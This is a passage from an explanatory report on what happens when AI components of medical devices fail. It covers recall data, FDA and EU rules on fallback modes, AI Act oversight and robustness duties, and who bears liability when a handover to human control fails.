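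As of September 8, Abiomed had reported no serious injuries or deaths associated with this group of faults. Two weeks earlier, an FDA alert that was also about controllers failing to recognise the cassette had cited 37 serious injuries and three deaths. The difference shows how much harm counts can depend on which devices and faults a notice covers. Recall Atlas' *Automated Impella Controller recall (Abiomed, Nov 2026)* (2026), a copy of an FDA entry, lists the later recall as Class I, which reflects the harm the faults could cause.

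### What recall and adverse-event data leave out

Recall databases were built to track defective products, and a fallback that works properly rarely produces its own defect report. Suppose 1,000 pacemakers enter a backup mode, ten patients faint, and the other 990 get a replacement without trouble. The rate of serious harm is 1%. If only 20 pacemakers entered the mode and ten patients fainted, the rate would be 50%. An adverse-event database might contain the same ten injuries in both cases. Boston Scientific's count of Safety Mode events is therefore unusually useful, but it can't show how many patients would have died without backup pacing.

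Manufacturers also hear about only some failures. Boston Scientific counts a malfunction in its performance statistics only after laboratory analysis of a returned device. It adjusts its figures for unreported patient deaths but not for unreported malfunctions, because it doesn't know how many malfunctions go unreported. Its definition of a malfunction "without compromised therapy" includes those in which critical protective pacing remains available. A pacemaker in a backup mode might meet that definition even though the patient has lost the settings that suited them.

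Searches of the same database can also produce different counts. Hauser and colleagues counted 13 deaths in four years of reports, while the conference abstract by largely the same team counted six in about eleven years. The published search included one more manufacturer, but that company's mode had no major events. The difference probably comes from how the researchers selected and classified reports, which are often short and incomplete. Death counts from this database are therefore only a rough guide.

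Neither recalls nor adverse-event reports reliably show whether the AI part of a device was at fault. FDA assigns each recall a cause, but a category such as "software design" is too broad to distinguish a model's wrong output from an ordinary programming error. FDA used it for the imaging recalls over security flaws, for example. An investigator needs the device's log, including the model's inputs and outputs, to determine whether the model, the sensor or the fallback harmed a patient.

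## What do laws and regulators require of a fallback?

No general rule in US or EU law requires manufacturers to provide a fallback for a failed AI component. But they are legally required to control risk, and a fallback is often the only reasonable way to do so. The most detailed advice on fallback modes is in FDA's closed-loop guidance, which isn't binding.

### Duties of US device makers

Since February 2, 2026, FDA's quality-system regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management at device companies. Manufacturers must manage risk during design, confirm that the finished design meets users' needs, and investigate complaints. These are general safety duties, and the regulation doesn't mention the loss of an AI function.

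The regulations can still lead to a fallback. Suppose a company designs a pump with a learned controller and lists "controller stops" as a hazard. If the risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria, the company has to reduce it, perhaps with a preset rate, and then show that the preset rate works. But the regulations don't name the hazard of a controller that keeps running and gives the wrong dose to an unusual patient, so a company that doesn't think of it may not design a fallback for it.

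The rule for insulin controllers is much more specific, but it applies to only one type of product. It requires treatment to stay safe when a connection drops, which includes the loss of a sensor signal, whether or not the controller uses machine learning.

### FDA's advice on AI software

FDA's main guidance on AI in devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has been a draft since January 2025. According to Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, the draft covers risks, data and the user interface over a product's whole life. Its advice on monitoring mainly concerns models whose performance changes after sale, rather than models that stop.

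FDA put the draft on its second-tier priority list for fiscal 2026 but did not finalize it that year. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA has moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. If FDA follows this plan, both should appear by the end of September 2027. The final version will still be advice, so a manufacturer may use another method if it can show that its device is safe.

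FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on plans that let a company get approval in advance for future changes to its AI software. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance covers all three main routes to the US market and sets out when a change still needs a new application. The plan is optional, but a company that has one must follow it to skip that application.

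Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law behind these plans, lets FDA require a plan to include notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. It doesn't require anything to take over when the device fails.

A plan can also allow updates that change how often the fallback is needed. In an invented example, a plan allows retraining as long as the model is right in at least 90% of the cases it answers. The old model abstained on 4% of 500 scans a day, so radiologists had to read 20 without help. The retrained model meets the accuracy requirement but abstains on 12%, so they must now read 60. If the plan sets no limit on abstentions, the company can release the update without checking whether the hospital has enough radiologists to read the extra scans.

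### Software that is not legally a device

All these duties depend on the software being a device. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition in section 520(o) of the same Act. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from a diagnostic test or sensor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
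- It gives recommendations to a health professional rather than to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

A program that reads X-rays fails the first condition, and an app that tells patients how much insulin to take fails the third. A program that suggests antibiotics to a doctor from the patient's record, and shows its reasons, may meet all four. If it does, its maker has no duty under device law to run a quality system, report malfunctions to FDA or plan for the program's failure.

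FDA had generally treated software that offers only one recommendation as a device, because it expected a list of options. In January 2026, FDA revised its policy on this exclusion. It now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is enforcement discretion, which FDA can withdraw, and it doesn't change the legal definition of a device.

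In theory, the fourth condition provides a sort of fallback, since a doctor who can check the reasoning should be able to manage without the software. The mammogram experiment makes that doubtful, because wrong suggestions often misled even very experienced radiologists.

Hospitals have some duties of their own regardless of how FDA classifies the software. HIPAA, the US health-privacy rules, requires them to have a contingency plan for their electronic patient information, including a way to continue critical processes in an emergency. The plan is meant to protect the data and might not cover an AI tool that uses it.

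Congress could change the law. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that a senator has released draft legislation that would give FDA new powers over AI, but the draft currently has no legal force.

### The EU's rule on single faults

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) comes closer to a general fallback duty. If a single fault occurs in a device that contains software, or in software that is itself a device, Annex I requires "appropriate means" to eliminate or reduce the resulting risks and any loss of performance as far as possible. This binding requirement already applies to a device whose AI component crashes, although the text doesn't mention AI.

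It applies less clearly to a wrong output. If a model works as designed but gives a wrong output for a patient unlike any in its training data, a manufacturer could argue that no fault has occurred. The MDR's general requirements on reliability and risk still apply, but they leave the manufacturer more room to decide what is good enough.

### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that AI counts as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. The EU requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The antibiotic program in the earlier example could therefore fall outside the device rules in the United States but be high-risk in the EU.

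Under the robustness requirements in Article 15 of the Act, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and manufacturers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. The Act adds that redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", may help. A manufacturer could therefore comply without a backup, but would have difficulty explaining how for a device that sustains life.

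Article 14, on human oversight, requires that, where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state. For a brain stimulator, the sensible reading is that the button ends adaptive control and leaves stimulation running at a fixed level. If a designer took "halt" literally and made the button stop stimulation altogether, pressing it could expose the patient to withdrawal.

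Like much of FDA's closed-loop guidance, the Article assumes that someone is there to act, but a person with an implant often has no one there to do so.

### A later start date and an unsettled law

These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, moved the start date for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Manufacturers therefore have no harmonised standard that shows how to meet the coming duty of resilience.

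If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the start date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A pump that first goes on sale in June 2028 could still be on sale in 2035 under the old rules. But if the company wanted to improve the pump's fallback, and the improvement counted as a significant change, the whole system would have to comply. That could discourage repairs like the one Boston Scientific made to its pacemakers after sale.

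The amendment also lets the European Commission narrow the AI Act's requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which requirements, and Articles 14 and 15 are both on the list of candidates. The single-fault rule overlaps with Article 15 on crashes and hardware faults, but it would be harder to call the two equivalent when a model keeps running but gives wrong outputs.

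A bigger change may follow from the Commission's separate December 2025 proposal to reform the device rules, which would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of its duties don't apply directly. Parliament's committees had earlier proposed the same move, but the final amendment to the Act made it only for machinery. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes that after such a move the Commission could write AI requirements into device law through later legislation. Parliament's health committee has since approved its version of the proposal. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that this version largely keeps the original. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, warns that the outcome depends on the final text and on whether the follow-up rules and standards are ready by August 2028.

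Until then, manufacturers have to plan for both laws. *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), confirms that one device may be subject to both and that a single body may assess it against both.

### Britain and the international principles

Device law in Great Britain is still based on older EU directives, which contain a similar single-fault rule for most devices. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had stronger duties to monitor their products after sale. The rule and the duties are both binding, but neither deals specifically with losing an AI function.

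The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs supervised trials called the AI Airlock, in which it and companies test products together to find out where existing rules fall short. One of the first five technologies, from Newton's Tree, was a service that monitors hospital AI tools for changes in performance. According to a government notice summarised by Newsroom America in October 2026, the Airlock supports the MHRA's plan to regulate AI devices over their whole life and to work more closely with the FDA. The trials create no duties for other manufacturers.

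The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group that includes FDA and the MHRA, published ten voluntary guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices in January 2025. Under these principles, developers should monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining. They should also assess the performance of the human and the AI together, which ought to include what happens when the AI stops working. The principles don't mention fallback modes.

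### How the texts compare

| Question | US quality-system rules | US rule for insulin controllers | EU device regulation | EU AI Act, from August 2028 | International principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a fallback exist? | Only if the risk analysis calls for one | Treatment must stay safe when a connection is lost | "Appropriate means" against single faults | Resilience is compulsory, a backup optional | Not mentioned |
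| Must the maker test it? | Yes, if it is part of the design | Yes | Yes, if it is part of the design | Yes, if it is a risk measure | General testing only |
| Must users know about it? | Under general labelling rules | Under general labelling rules | Yes, what to do after a malfunction | Yes, the measures for human oversight | General information on limits |
| Must the device log it? | No general duty | Yes | No general duty | Yes, events that may signal a risk | No |
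| Must it last after support ends? | No | No | No | No | No |

The AI Act's logging duty is its clearest addition. For most US devices, a similar record is only something FDA recommends.

The bottom row is the most worrying for people with implants. EU law requires manufacturers to give notice, normally six months ahead, if they expect to stop supplying a device and this could cause serious harm. That gives hospitals time to find another product, but the rule doesn't oblige anyone to reprogram or repair the devices already in patients. A company that runs out of money, as Second Sight nearly did, may be unable to help whatever the law requires.

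### Who answers for a failed handover

Suppose a blood-pressure pump loses its learned controller at 3 am. The alarm sounds, but the nurse can't change the rate because nobody gave her the password, and the patient suffers kidney damage. Several parties could be responsible:

- The manufacturer, if the pump should have kept a safe rate by itself or made it easier to take over.
- The model's supplier, if it withdrew or changed the model without warning.
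- The hospital, if it didn't issue passwords, train the night staff or act on earlier faults.
- The nurse, if she ignored the alarm or did something that a competent nurse would not have done.

The nurse is the easiest person to blame because she was the last to touch the pump, but she had the least influence over the design, the password policy and the supplier's contract. Courts generally judge a clinician by what a reasonable colleague would have done in the same position, and that colleague couldn't have changed the rate either.

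In the United States, a patient's chances of winning a lawsuit against the manufacturer depend partly on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims over the design of a device that went through premarket approval, the strictest route to market. Pacemakers and brain stimulators usually take that route. Insulin controllers such as Omnipod 5 reach the market by comparison with an earlier product, and claims over them face fewer obstacles. People with implants, who have the most to lose from a bad fallback, may therefore find it hardest to sue over its design. A patient can still win a claim that a particular unit departed from its approved specification, so someone harmed in Safety Mode might do better to sue over the defective battery than over the mode's sensing settings.

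The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished device. If both are liable, the injured person can recover the full amount from either. A company that supplies a foundation model for a medical device could therefore face a claim from a patient it has never dealt with. The patient still has to show a defect, and it is unclear whether a model's failure to answer because it declined would count as one.

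From August 2028, the AI Act will also require hospitals in the EU to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The nurse without a password, for example, has the responsibility but not the authority. A broader training duty already applies, but the 2026 amendment weakened it. Hospitals must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

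### Fixed rules or flexibility

The argument over moving medical devices out of most of the AI Act was largely about how much the law itself should specify. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), from the campaign group Health Action International, opposes the move because safeguards would then depend on future legislation and standards, with no guarantee of when these would arrive or what they would cover, while patients were already being treated with the products. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues for the industry that the same requirements could be placed in device law, where assessors would judge them in their full clinical context, but it concedes that the gap between the two regimes is a real risk.

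In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only given itself more time.

The best argument for flexible rules is that no single fallback is safe for every device. A law that required automatic shut-off would suit an opioid pump but kill a patient on a heart-lung machine. Detailed rules also become outdated, and a company might keep an old fallback because it still meets them.

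But flexibility relies on the manufacturer's own estimate of the risk, which can be badly wrong, as Boston Scientific's first estimate for its older pacemakers was. The rules also let the company choose the settings for Safety Mode when it went on sale.

The US insulin rule is a reasonable compromise. It specifies the result the fallback must achieve and requires tests and logs to prove it, but leaves the design to the manufacturer. This approach is harder to apply to a learned controller that makes errors it doesn't detect. A lost connection is easy to define and simulate, but regulators have no equally clear test for when a model is wrong about a patient.
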